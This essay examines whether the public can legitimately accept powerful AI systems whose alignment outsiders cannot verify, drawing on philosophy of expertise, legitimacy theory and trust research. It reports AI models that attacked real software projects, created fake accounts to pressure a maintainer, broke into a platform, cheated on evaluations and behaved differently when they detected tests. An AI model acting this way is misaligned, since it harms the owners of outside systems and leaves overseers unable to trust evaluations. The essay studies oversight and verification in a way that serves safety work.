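# Public legitimacy of deploying powerful AI whose alignment outsiders cannot check

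## What the public is asked to accept

Suppose an AI company announces a new model that can work on its own for days at a time. Software firms can have it write and deploy code, banks can let it move money, and government agencies can let it decide benefit claims. The company says the model is aligned, which roughly means that it does what the people responsible for it want even when they are not looking. The claim is true, but nobody outside the company can confirm it. The people whose savings and benefits the model would handle must then decide, mostly through their governments, whether to let it run.

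Much of the example is already ordinary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell models that work as agents, carrying out long tasks by taking actions on a computer. The unusual part is that the company's claim is true and the company knows it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a summary of testing by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, states that alignment is not solved and that developers cannot yet guarantee that their agents will always behave as intended. A real company making this announcement today would therefore be claiming more than it could establish even for itself. If we grant the company its claim, a narrower question remains about what a true statement is worth to people who cannot check it.

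An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers and users legitimately intend, including when nobody is watching. The word "legitimately" rules out a model that faithfully serves a fraudster. "Reliably" makes alignment a claim about what the system would do in situations that have not come up yet, which is the main reason it is hard to check. AISI (2026) used nearly the same definition when it investigated an incident from July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it, though no harm resulted.

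An outsider is anyone without the developer's access to the model, its training and its internal records. This includes voters, most scientists and often the regulator. Verifying a claim means confirming it with evidence that does not depend on the word of the party making it. A company's own safety report is therefore not verification, even if the company is honest. For this reason, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed third-party auditing as an alternative to developers assessing their own claims.

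An honest developer can still give an incomplete account. In July 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and it disclosed three incidents. In August, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. They came across it while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic reported all of this itself, and there is no sign of bad faith.

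### What outside checking consists of

Most of the evidence is behavioral. Testers give a model a task in a staged situation where it could misbehave, and record what it does. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a careful example. The testers varied how much autonomy the model had and whether it faced replacement, among other things, and checked that the models could not reliably tell the staged sessions from real use. They found no confirmed sabotage in four models. The result covers only the scenarios the testers thought of, as Souly acknowledges, and an agent working in a bank or a ministry will meet others. A clean record across any number of scenarios is weaker evidence of alignment than one clear act of sabotage would have been of misalignment.

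Even the bad results are open to dispute. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts, who disagreed about whether misbehavior in a staged test means much. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated the July incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, and their results give some reason to take such misbehavior seriously. They replayed the original test in simulation and found that the model often justified its attacks by reasoning, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. This suggests that asking a model about its intentions is a poor substitute for observing its behavior. Scores can also mislead, since every model that AISI tested for cheating on its evaluations attempted it.

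Another approach is to examine the model's internals. A model consists of a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, and interpretability researchers try to work out from the activity of those numbers what the model is representing as it runs. Anthropic does this with its own models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that an investigator with interpretability tools goes through each transcript from a behavioral audit, and a judge then scores from 1 to 10 how strongly a particular internal state shows up and whether it connects to anything the model did. A score of 1 means that the state is absent from the readouts, but it could still be present in the model. The company whose claim needs checking carries out this examination itself, and outsiders get the scores.

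An auditor can see things that the public cannot, but no audit now available would settle the matter in the opening example, whatever the company was willing to pay or reveal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of assurance that an audit of a leading AI developer might provide, from the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, where they could rule out any material deception by the company. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and according to the paper the upper two are not yet technically or organizationally feasible. Even an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks if the model or the software around it changes.

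The terms of access matter as much as the methods. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning, and gave up any right to approve the public report. These terms were better than earlier ones, but each company could still redact its own non-public information and could withdraw partway through without any announcement. METR also acknowledges that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by three METR researchers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026), was based on the company's report alone, and Anthropic could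 have vetoed its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, but readers have to take that on trust, along with the contents of the company's report. METR expects different terms in future.

### Evaluation awareness

More access and more tests would help with much of this, but they would help less with evaluation awareness, in which an AI model recognizes or suspects that someone is testing it. In AISI's testing, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure.

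In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, software in diesel cars detected the official test and cut emissions while it ran. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model could behave differently during tests without anyone intending it, and the effect on the evidence would be the same. As a hypothetical example, suppose an outsider initially thinks a model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and an aligned model would pass a certain test 99 percent of the time. If a misaligned model would pass only 20 percent of the time, a pass raises the probability of alignment to 83 percent. If the misaligned model can detect the test and behave well during it, so that it passes 95 percent of the time, a pass raises the probability to just 51 percent. A test informs outsiders only to the extent that aligned and misaligned models would behave differently on it, so repeating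 a test that both would pass adds very little.

The evidence on whether awareness changes behavior is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. Cheating dropped from 34 to 7 percent of attempts for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 percent for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Anthropic examined the internals of Mythos 5.2 and rated evaluation awareness at 6 or higher on the ten-point scale in 43 percent of audit transcripts. In that range, the awareness connects to a concrete choice. (AISI's 96 percent includes every case where the possibility came up at all.) But as cheema complains, Anthropic published almost nothing on which way those choices went, or how far.

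OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving them in opposite directions. This may fit with peralice's result better than it first appears to, since the line added there also described what the benchmark measured.

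So tests don't always make a model look better than it is. Outsiders don't know how a model's behavior in tests relates to its behavior in use, and finding out requires records of real use, which the developer holds. The obvious fallback is to watch models at work, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

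This is also why demanding openness does not solve the problem. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) contrasts today's leading models with COMPAS, a statistical tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Defendants cannot inspect COMPAS because its formula is a trade secret. If a court forced the owner to publish the formula, anyone with statistical training could assess it. Rost argues that even full access to the weights (the numbers that make up the model) and the training logs would not be enough to assess a model that can detect an evaluation and adjust to it. This contrast seems sound, but Rost's wider pattern rests on one analyst's ratings of six cases, and the paper offers it as a hypothesis.

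### Legitimacy and trust

Whoever deploys a model that decides benefit claims has power over the claimants. Such power has normative legitimacy if those who exercise it have the right to do so, and sociological legitimacy if the people subject to it believe it is exercised rightfully. Opinion polls can measure only sociological legitimacy, which a company may gain through good publicity without having the right to exercise the power.

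Rost borrows a demanding test of normative legitimacy from political theory. The people bound by a decision must have access to the reasons for it, so that they can judge whether reasonable people could accept those reasons. A developer's statement that "our internal evaluations satisfied us" does badly on this test even when it is true. Alignment does not confer legitimacy by itself, and the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that even a benevolent AI can lack it.

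Trust is similarly distinct from trustworthiness. To trust someone is to rely on them without checking, and a trustworthy person deserves that reliance. People trust swindlers, and they distrust honest firms in industries with a bad name. The company in the opening example is trustworthy on the point at issue, but the public has no way to see that. Being right about one model would not be enough either. *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, which AI policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote before the US election of November 2024, lists what outsiders would need to be confident of. Among other things, they would need to know that what a developer says about its risks and about how people use its technology is complete and accurate, and that they would see some warning, well in advance, if its intentions were to change.

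### Four possible outcomes

If the public accepts an aligned model, it gets the benefits and suffers no harm from misalignment. The decision may still have been a poor one if people believed whatever a confident company told them, because the same trust would leave them defenseless against a misaligned model later.

If the public accepts a misaligned model, it hands accounts, code and official decisions to a system that pursues goals other than the intended ones. Outside checks will not have revealed the misalignment, so people are likely to learn of it from the damage. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, learned this way in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into it and METR had to reconstruct their conduct afterwards. By the time people find out, other institutions may depend on the model, and switching it off will also do harm.

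Rejecting an aligned model forfeits the good it would have done. This loss is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the particular claim that an official would have paid sooner with the model's help. Rejection also affects what developers do next, because a company that spent years on alignment gets the same reception as one that did no alignment work. Brundage expected developers to cut more corners on safety if they could not credibly show that their systems were benign, since each would fear that less careful rivals were getting ahead.

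The public is right to reject deployment of a misaligned model, but the outcome is still bad. The public has no useful system, and the company has a dangerous one that it may keep using internally. METR studied this kind of internal use and concluded that agents inside the four participating companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small deployments without human permission, though not highly robust ones. The public also cannot learn from having been right, because from outside this refusal looks exactly like the mistaken refusal of an aligned model.

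The public can decide whether to accept a model, but it has no control over whether the model is aligned. It sees much the same announcement and test results either way, so whichever policy it adopts on that evidence will either accept some misaligned models or refuse some aligned ones. If evidence about the model cannot improve the odds by much, the public is left with evidence about the people who vouch for it.

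People may accept a powerful AI because they trust its developers and regulators, without verification that it is aligned. Whether that is reasonable depends on what they could know when they decided, not on how the deployment turned out. They could still have evidence about the developer and the regulator, such as how each has behaved before, who pays them, and what they stand to lose by being wrong. It also matters whether the regulator has seen anything that the company did not choose to show. If not, the regulator is an outsider too, and trusting it is little more than trusting the company.

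## When it is reasonable to accept what one cannot check

A skeptic would reply that evidence about the people who vouch for a model can never be enough. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who holds power over people must justify it with reasons that those people can assess.
2. The people subject to a powerful AI system cannot assess the evidence that it is aligned.
3. The word of a party that profits when others believe it does not fill the gap.
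4. Therefore it is illegitimate to deploy a powerful AI system on trust alone.

The conclusion is about normative legitimacy, so a favorable poll would not refute it, nor would a later discovery that the model had been aligned all along.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defends a version of the first premise. Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return, and asks separately what the power is for, how its holder uses it, and who is entitled to hold it. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) adopts Lazar's questions and illustrates the last one with a magistrate, who may set bail conditions when an ordinary member of the public may not, even one with better judgment.

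Lazar adds a publicity requirement, under which reasonably competent members of a community must be able to find out whether those who govern them do so legitimately. Suppose a town uses a computer to pick 100 special litter constables at random, notifies each of them privately and keeps no record. The next day one of them tells you to pick up litter you did not drop. The constable truthfully claims to have been appointed but cannot prove it, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to confer any authority.

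The example does not quite carry over to alignment, because the town kept the appointment itself secret. A legislature could authorize a model publicly, after a debate and a recorded vote, while nobody knew for certain whether the model was aligned. Lazar holds that citizens need to know which rules a system applies, what information it relies on, how easily its decisions would flip, and who answers for them, but he does not ask for an account of the model's inner workings. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent thousands of debt notices to people who had supposedly received too much in benefits. A class action revealed that the system improperly relied on averaging people's incomes, a fault that people can recognize without knowing anything about machine learning.

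The requirement of public justification should be strict where the stakes are high and the holder of power governs others, and looser elsewhere. The strict requirement applies to a model that decides benefit claims. A looser one applies to a software firm that tries out a coding model on its own products, since the firm is mostly risking its own business. Agents that might break into strangers' computers are a harder case, because they govern nobody but expose people to danger without their agreement. It seems right to ask for a public justification there too.

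So the first premise holds for the deployments that matter most. But the reasons it requires could be reasons to rely on someone who has seen the technical evidence about the model, rather than the evidence itself, and the second premise does not rule those out.

### Believing on someone else's word

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that much of what we rationally believe rests on good reasons to think that someone else has the evidence. If one person has evidence for a claim, and a second person lacks it but has good reasons to think the first person has it, then the second person has good reasons to believe the claim, even without being able to follow the evidence. Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given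 number. If it were irrational to believe something on another's word, these physicists could not rationally have believed their own paper's results. People who insisted on checking everything for themselves would hold cruder and less reliable beliefs than people who deferred.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the second premise settles the matter, but it comes with restrictions that help the skeptic. A chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who has the evidence. The company in the example knows its model is aligned, but real developers may not have that evidence, given AISI's view that they cannot yet guarantee how their agents will behave. A public that trusts a regulator that trusts a developer would then be relying on evidence that nobody has.

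Hardwig also allows laypeople to refuse to defer when an expert has a stake in the outcome, is acting in bad faith, or is covering for colleagues. Such personal objections carry more weight from a layperson than from a fellow expert, because a fellow expert can test the argument and will eventually discover a colleague's bias, while a layperson has only the expert's word. When experts disagree, the layperson should suspend judgment or admit to choosing on non-rational grounds.

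Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objected to the suggestion in Hardwig's work that reliance on experts is blind, and argued that laypeople can do a little better. A novice faced with two experts who disagree can look at how they argue with each other, how many other experts agree with each, and their credentials, interests and track records. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, used a similar idea to defend democracy. Although voters cannot judge climate science, they can judge whether climate scientists are expert, honest and responsive to criticism, and whether they agree. Anderson argued that anyone with a high school education and web access can do this, mostly by reading Wikipedia and following its links.

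*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that novices will do badly if they try to settle the technical question themselves, and is also pessimistic about having them assess the experts' reliability instead. How well this alternative works probably depends on the field, so the criteria for judging reliability need to be tested on AI developers.

### Judging AI developers from outside

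The developers do well on expertise. Anderson ranks sources from laypeople up to the leaders of a field, and many researchers at the largest AI companies would rank near the top. They also know their own models better than anyone else.

Experts have reached no consensus that a particular model is aligned comparable to their consensus on climate change. Anderson could point to a survey in which 97 percent of the climatologists who actively published on climate change agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming, and to a literature review in which no paper rejected the theory. The experts whom Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed about AI disagreed about how much to infer from misbehavior in a staged test. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment until a consensus forms, but a government cannot suspend its decision in the same way, because waiting amounts to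 refusing deployment for the time being.

Even where several bodies do agree, their agreement may be worth little. Goldman shows this with a short piece of probability theory. Call the claim that the model is aligned H, the developer's statement that it is aligned X, and the regulator's agreement Y. The two statements together should shift an outsider's odds on H by this factor:

P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)

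The first fraction measures how much more likely the developer is to make the statement if it is true than if it is false. The second measures how much more likely the regulator is to agree if the statement is true than if it is false, given that the developer has made it. If the regulator would be just as likely to agree with a false statement as with a true one, the second fraction equals 1 and the regulator's agreement adds no evidence.

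Invented numbers can illustrate how much a regulator's own tests matter. Suppose the developer would call its model aligned 90 percent of the time if it were, and 60 percent of the time if it were not, because the developer can be mistaken or tempted. An outsider who starts from even odds should be 60 percent confident that the model is aligned after hearing the developer say so. If a regulator reads only the developer's file, and approves 80 percent of such files whether or not the model is aligned, its approval should leave the outsider's confidence at 60 percent. If the regulator instead runs its own tests, and approves 80 percent of aligned models but only 20 percent of misaligned ones, its approval should raise that confidence to 86 percent. Evaluation awareness would lower this figure by bringing the regulator's two approval rates closer together.

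In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that agreement without independence is always worthless. Coady also argues that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. The dispute makes little difference here, because although a regulator with a record of judging well which companies to believe might add some evidence by believing this one, it still could not catch an error that the company had missed.

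The developers' interests count against them more clearly. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavorable conclusions in 38 percent of the studies sponsored by nonprofits and 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may choose to sponsor studies of drugs they already expect to do well, so bias may not explain the whole gap. A reader who knew nothing else about a study would still be wise to ask who paid for it. An AI developer that declares its own model safe to sell has the same kind of interest in a favorable result as a drug company that sponsors a study.

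Outside evaluators also have interests, even when they take no money from the developer. METR, for example, depends on good relations with the companies it examines. Goldman worries more about bias across a whole field, because a novice then finds the same slant in every expert they consult. Researchers competing for funds may exaggerate what their methods can establish. In AI, the distortion could go either way, since some people gain when the public thinks a model is safe and others gain when the public is alarmed.

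A track record is perhaps the best evidence a novice can have. Goldman explains how a novice can use one. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to tell. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right has demonstrated expertise to people who know no astronomy. The same goes for a mechanic whose customers can see that the car now starts.

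Claims about alignment are harder to judge by track record. A visible failure can quickly refute such a claim, but there will never be a point at which everyone can see that it was true. The record also covers earlier models, while the public is deciding about a new one. A developer can still build up a record of specific predictions, such as how often its agents will exceed their permissions, which others later compare with logs of what the agents did. So far the evidence is thin and not very encouraging. Anthropic's disclosure of the incident that its own search had missed is evidence of its honesty, but the miss casts some doubt on its ability to find out what its models have done.

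The remaining criterion is openness to criticism, which Anderson treats as a sign that people base their claims on a responsible use of their skills. Warning signs include refusing without good reason to share data or methods, going to the press before going to other experts, and repeating a claim after someone has refuted it. Suppose a person who denies evolution says that there are no transitional fossils, and a paleontologist lists a series of them leading from a four-legged land animal to the modern whale. If the denier just repeats the claim, even a listener who knows nothing about whales can tell that the denier hasn't answered the paleontologist. Saying that two of the animals were reptiles would have been false, but it would have addressed the evidence.

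The public can apply this test to an AI company without understanding its models. When cheema complains about a gap in Anthropic's published results, anyone can see whether the company answers that point or a different one. The test is harder to apply to secrecy. Secrecy fails Anderson's criterion only when there is no good reason for it, and developers have a respectable reason to withhold the weights of their best models, since thieves could misuse them. But outsiders who accept that reason still lack the evidence, so they need someone trustworthy to examine it for them.

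People may not apply such criteria even when they can. Anderson reports an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, who showed people photographs and impressive credentials of supposed climate experts. When the expert called global warming a high risk, 89 percent of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values judged the expert trustworthy and knowledgeable, but only 23 percent of those with hierarchical and individualist values did. When the same experts called it a low risk, the figures were 51 and 86 percent. AI may divide people along different lines, but there is little reason to expect them to be better at judging a source's reliability separately from its message.

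The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued, beginning with her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that public bodies are wrong to aim at increasing trust, as they often do. Trust is worth having when people place it in the trustworthy, but misplaced trust does damage. A campaign that persuaded the public to trust AI developers in general would help careless developers as much as careful ones. O'Neill recommends giving people usable evidence of honesty, competence and reliability, and notes that a party can supply some of it by making itself vulnerable. For example, a shop that takes back unwanted goods gives customers a reason to believe its claims about those goods.

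That qualifies the third premise of the skeptic's argument. An interested party's word alone is weak evidence, but it is stronger if the party stands to lose heavily by being wrong, and stronger still if people who don't share its interests have been able to look for mistakes.

### Being right and having the right

If voters had excellent reasons to believe a company's safety team, they would have reasons to believe that the model was aligned. But it would not follow that the team had the right to decide to deploy it.

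David Estlund presses this point in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He grants that political questions can have correct answers and that some people know them better than others do, but he argues that being right does not by itself give anyone the authority to rule. Any group put forward as the experts will face reasonable objections about who chose them and what biases they share. The gap between expertise and authority is especially wide for AI, because whether to deploy a model is only partly a technical question. A safety team may be the best judge of how likely a model is to misbehave, but how much risk other people should bear, and for whose benefit, is a question of values. Anderson too denies that scientists have special expertise on values.

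In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls held that when citizens and officials justify the basic terms of political life, they may rely on scientific conclusions only where these are not controversial. The claim that a given model is aligned would currently fail this test. Rawls meant the rule for constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, so applying it to a license for one product would stretch it. It would perhaps not be a stretch if the product were to make a large share of a government's decisions. The rule would also prevent opponents of deployment from resting their case on a contested prediction of catastrophe. Both sides can use the less contested fact that nobody can yet verify alignment, which is a reason for safeguards whichever side is right about the model.

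Lazar argues that the right to deploy, if it does not come from expertise, comes from authorization by the people subject to the power. This authorization works rather like consent. Consent means little if people don't know what they are agreeing to, and they must be able to withdraw it. Lazar concludes that those who govern by algorithm owe an explanation to the whole political community, as well as to the individuals they make decisions about. A claimant who received the right amount may have no complaint, but fellow citizens still do if the official had no authority to use the algorithm.

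Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, asks what would lead people to recognize the power of AI systems as rightful, and proposes three principles:

- Integration means that consequential rules for AI come from institutions that a country already treats as entitled to make rules, such as its legislature or a public agency.
- Familiarity means that the rules and the reasons for them appear in forms that people know how to use, for example a plain-language rulebook with a log of changes.
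- Contestation means that a person can challenge a decision and get a second look from an impartial reviewer, who has guaranteed access to the records and can put things right.

Abiri bases the case for these principles partly on the experience of social media. The platforms gave people far more opportunity to speak and organize, but they still faced a crisis of legitimacy because users asked why a handful of firms should set the rules. Meta responded by creating an Oversight Board, which reviews some of its content decisions much as a court would. In Abiri's view, such procedures can make a company's use of its power less arbitrary, but they do not justify its having that power.

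These are claims about sociological legitimacy. Abiri cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which the outward forms of legality made respondents in China see policies, including online censorship, as more legitimate, even without independent courts or guarantees of rights. The same forms can presumably win acceptance for an unsafe AI system. Abiri recognizes this danger and warns against rules that bind nobody and appeals that never change an outcome. To serve normative legitimacy as well, the principles have to give people real control.

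Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that people outside a company can contest its decisions only if they can organize, the company does not hold all the relevant powers itself, and they have sources of information that it does not control. Companies' own consultations tend not to meet these conditions, because the company usually chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers.

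### If only results matter

On a simpler view, power is justified if it does more good than the alternatives, so a model that is in fact safe and useful needs no further authorization. Richard Arneson has defended a similar view of democracy, that it is worth keeping only because, and only as long as, it produces better results than other systems. The view is appealing in medicine, where most patients would choose a treatment that works better for unknown reasons over one that doctors understand.

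Lazar replies that we would have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kindly dictator. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) similarly hold that parts of the democratic process have value apart from their results, and that language models should not take over those parts. Lazar's reply will not persuade someone who cares only about results, because it assumes that something else matters too.

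A better reply is that, even if the view is right, people can only act on it by deploying a model when they have sufficient evidence that it is safe. The medical example works because, as Lazar points out, trials can measure whether the treatment helps, and patients have good grounds for trusting doctors whose interests largely match their own. Where an AI system lacks similar evidence and grounds for trust, a person who cares about results has as much reason to hesitate as anyone else.

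Suppose refusing to deploy counts as zero, and let G be the gain from deploying an aligned model and L the loss from deploying a misaligned one. Deployment is worth it on average only if the probability of alignment is greater than L / (G + L). If the loss would be nine times the gain, the probability must be above 90 percent. In the earlier example, the regulator's own tests brought outsiders to 86 percent, so they should refuse. But if a public body could halt the deployment at the first sign of trouble, and this cut the loss to four times the gain, the threshold would drop to 80 percent and the same evidence would be enough.

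The results view therefore also supports checking AI systems and being able to stop them, independently of anyone's democratic rights. The reply shows that "the system is safe" is not a reason to drop safeguards when people need those safeguards to know whether it is safe. It does not show that authorization matters for its own sake, and a committed defender of the results view could accept an unelected regulator that did the job well. If the possible loss is enormous and sudden, the threshold is close to certainty, and the power to stop the system does not lower it because stopping would come too late. The results view then sets a standard at least as strict as the skeptic's.

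### Five conditions for reasonable acceptance

The skeptic is right that a public with nothing to go on except a developer's assurance should not accept a powerful AI system, even if the assurance is true. The arguments still allow for acceptance without verification when five conditions hold. The list of conditions is a summary, and no single author proposes all of it.

1. There is a relevant safety record. This comes from Goldman's case for track records and from Lazar's remark that we tolerate opaque treatments because trials have measured their effects. To be relevant, the record has to cover similar systems doing similar work at similar stakes.
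2. The people who check the system have no stake in the result. Hardwig, Goldman and Anderson all treat a financial or professional interest as a reason to discount testimony, and Cohen and Suzor want power divided for a related reason.
3. The checkers have enough access to find a failure if there is one. Goldman's formula supplies the reason, because approval is informative only if the checker would have been less likely to approve a misaligned model. Abiri asks for guaranteed access on behalf of those who review decisions.
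4. A publicly answerable body can stop the deployment. Estlund's distinction between expert and boss supports this, as do Lazar's account of authorization as something people can withdraw and Abiri's principle of integration. It also fits Paul Slovic's finding that few things would raise trust in a nuclear plant as much as a local board with the power to close it.
5. After harm, the developer discloses what happened and the victims receive compensation. Abiri's principle of contestation includes remedies that make people whole, and Anderson counts selective reporting as a form of dishonesty. O'Neill's point about vulnerability gives a further reason, since a developer that will have to pay for its mistakes has more to lose by vouching for a bad model.

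None of the five conditions requires outsiders to verify alignment. Together they give people reasons to think that someone competent and disinterested has looked for problems, and that people's losses will be limited if that search missed any. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and the degree the public should demand depends on the harm the system could do to them.

Some of these conditions can also be met without the others. An academic with no ties to the industry may be independent but have no access to the system, while an evaluator working inside the company may have extensive access that the company can withdraw. A new kind of system has no track record and can acquire one only by being allowed to operate, which is a reason to deploy it first where failures would be small and reversible. Compensation is possible only if someone can still pay after the harm and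 someone is left to receive the money.

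## How much trust one failure costs

When outsiders cannot verify that a system is safe, they rely heavily on its record, and one accident can spoil a record that took decades to build. The psychologist Paul Slovic's asymmetry principle, the best-known account of the resulting loss of trust, holds that trust is easier to destroy than to create (*Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, 1993).

Slovic and colleagues gave 103 students 45 invented news items about the management of a nuclear power plant. The students said whether each item would raise or lower their trust in the managers and rated the size of the change from 1 to 7. Half gave a 6 or 7 to news that the plant's neighbors were in worse health than average, but only 18.3 percent did so for news of better-than-average health. The strongest trust-building item was a board of local citizens with legal power to shut the plant, which 38.4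 percent rated 6 or 7, an ordinary share for a piece of bad news.

*A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) reports a re-analysis of the full ratings, in which bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points on average and good news raised it by 3.07. Falsified records did the most damage, followed by employees drunk on the job, the lack of an adequate emergency plan, and a cover-up. A serious accident that the staff brought under control did less damage than any other bad news except the plant's failure to give to local charities. Among the 26 pieces of good news, a year without problems ranked near the bottom. A local advisory board ranked third, so some of the appeal of the citizens' board may have come from local involvement rather than from its power to close the plant.

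Slovic gave four reasons for the asymmetry:

1. Bad news usually arrives as a definite event, such as an accident or a lie. Good news is often indistinct, and it is hard to say how many good events a day of safe operation amounts to.
2. When people notice both kinds of news, they give the bad news more weight.
3. People find the sources of bad news more credible. In a later experiment that Eiser and White describe, people were more inclined to trust a message that a food coloring was harmful than a message that it was safe.
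4. Distrust feeds on itself. People who distrust an institution avoid the contact that might change their minds, and they interpret whatever it does next in the light of their suspicion. After Three Mile Island, supporters of nuclear power pointed to the safety systems that had worked, while opponents pointed to operators who had not understood what was going wrong.

The study has two weaknesses: the students were predicting their reactions to hypothetical events, and the good and bad items aren't always equally strong evidence. A leaking plant could make its neighbors ill, but even a perfectly run plant would not make them healthier than average, so their good health is weak evidence about the plant. A student who rated the two health items differently was therefore not necessarily overreacting to bad news.

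### Prior beliefs and the kind of news

Slovic's students may also have disliked nuclear power before they read anything. If so, the bad news affected them more partly because it confirmed what they already thought, and the same experiment on a more popular industry might give different results.

*New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) used two surveys about the nuclear and food industries to test how well earlier trust survives new information. Both the news and people's earlier trust affected how much they trusted an industry afterwards, so a failure doesn't reduce everyone's trust to the same level. People who distrusted an industry still trusted it less than others did after hearing good news about it. In one of the surveys, they also judged bad news to be more informative than good news.

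Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, tried to separate the two explanations by surveying 396 people about genetically modified food in Britain, where opinion leaned against it. As in Slovic's study, bad news had more effect than good news overall. But people with clear views for or against the technology mostly interpreted events to fit those views, and that alone would produce an overall asymmetry in a sample with many opponents. Among people with intermediate views, bad news still had more effect. This may be the most important result for AI, if much of the public has yet to make up its mind about the companies that develop it.

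Eiser and White found that the asymmetry depended on the industry. They attributed the same 12 events either to the nuclear industry or to the pharmaceutical industry, which their participants viewed less negatively. Bad news had the larger effect for nuclear power, but good news had the larger effect for pharmaceuticals. They found a similar contrast between food colorings and vitamins. Real events also suggest that attitudes can be hard to change. Eiser and colleagues had surveyed people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl disaster. When they surveyed the same people afterward, opinion had shifted only modestly against it, and each person's earlier view still strongly predicted their later one. Similarly, people's trust five months before the Fukushima accident predicted how they responded to it.

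These results don't refute Slovic, who had already noted that earlier trust affects how people interpret events. They suggest that the asymmetry is strongest for an industry that people already dislike or have no settled opinion about. An industry with goodwill can survive a failure that would ruin one without it, although goodwill can also lead people to excuse a failure they should take seriously.

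The effect of news on trust also depends on whether it concerns a single event or a policy that affects many events, such as careful selection and training of staff. Eiser and White found that, on a scale running up to 3 points, a good event raised trust by 0.83 and a bad event lowered it by 1.55. Good policies raised trust by 1.69, and bad policies lowered it by almost the same amount, 1.68. A company trying to regain trust may therefore do better to change how it operates, and let people see the change, than to publicize particular successes.

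In one experiment, Eiser and White varied whether a plant's managers had judged a danger correctly and whether they had been open about it. In one case, the managers shut down the plant and warned residents, then found that the warning system was faulty. This open false alarm raised trust more than an open warning about a real danger did. In another case, managers admitted that they had wrongly ignored signs of corrosion in a storage tank, which led to a toxic release. Trust fell, but much less than when managers missed a danger and concealed it. Eiser and White called the findings preliminary, and they tested only single incidents. People might well lose patience with a company that routinely raised false alarms.

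Participants could punish a cover-up only because the experimenters had told them about it, so their reactions don't show that honesty is always in a company's interest. A manager deciding whether to disclose an error compares the certain damage from admitting it with the greater damage from exposure, multiplied by the chance that someone finds out. If outsiders have little access, that chance is small and concealment may look attractive. Giving independent checkers access therefore helps find failures and also gives a company a selfish reason to report them.

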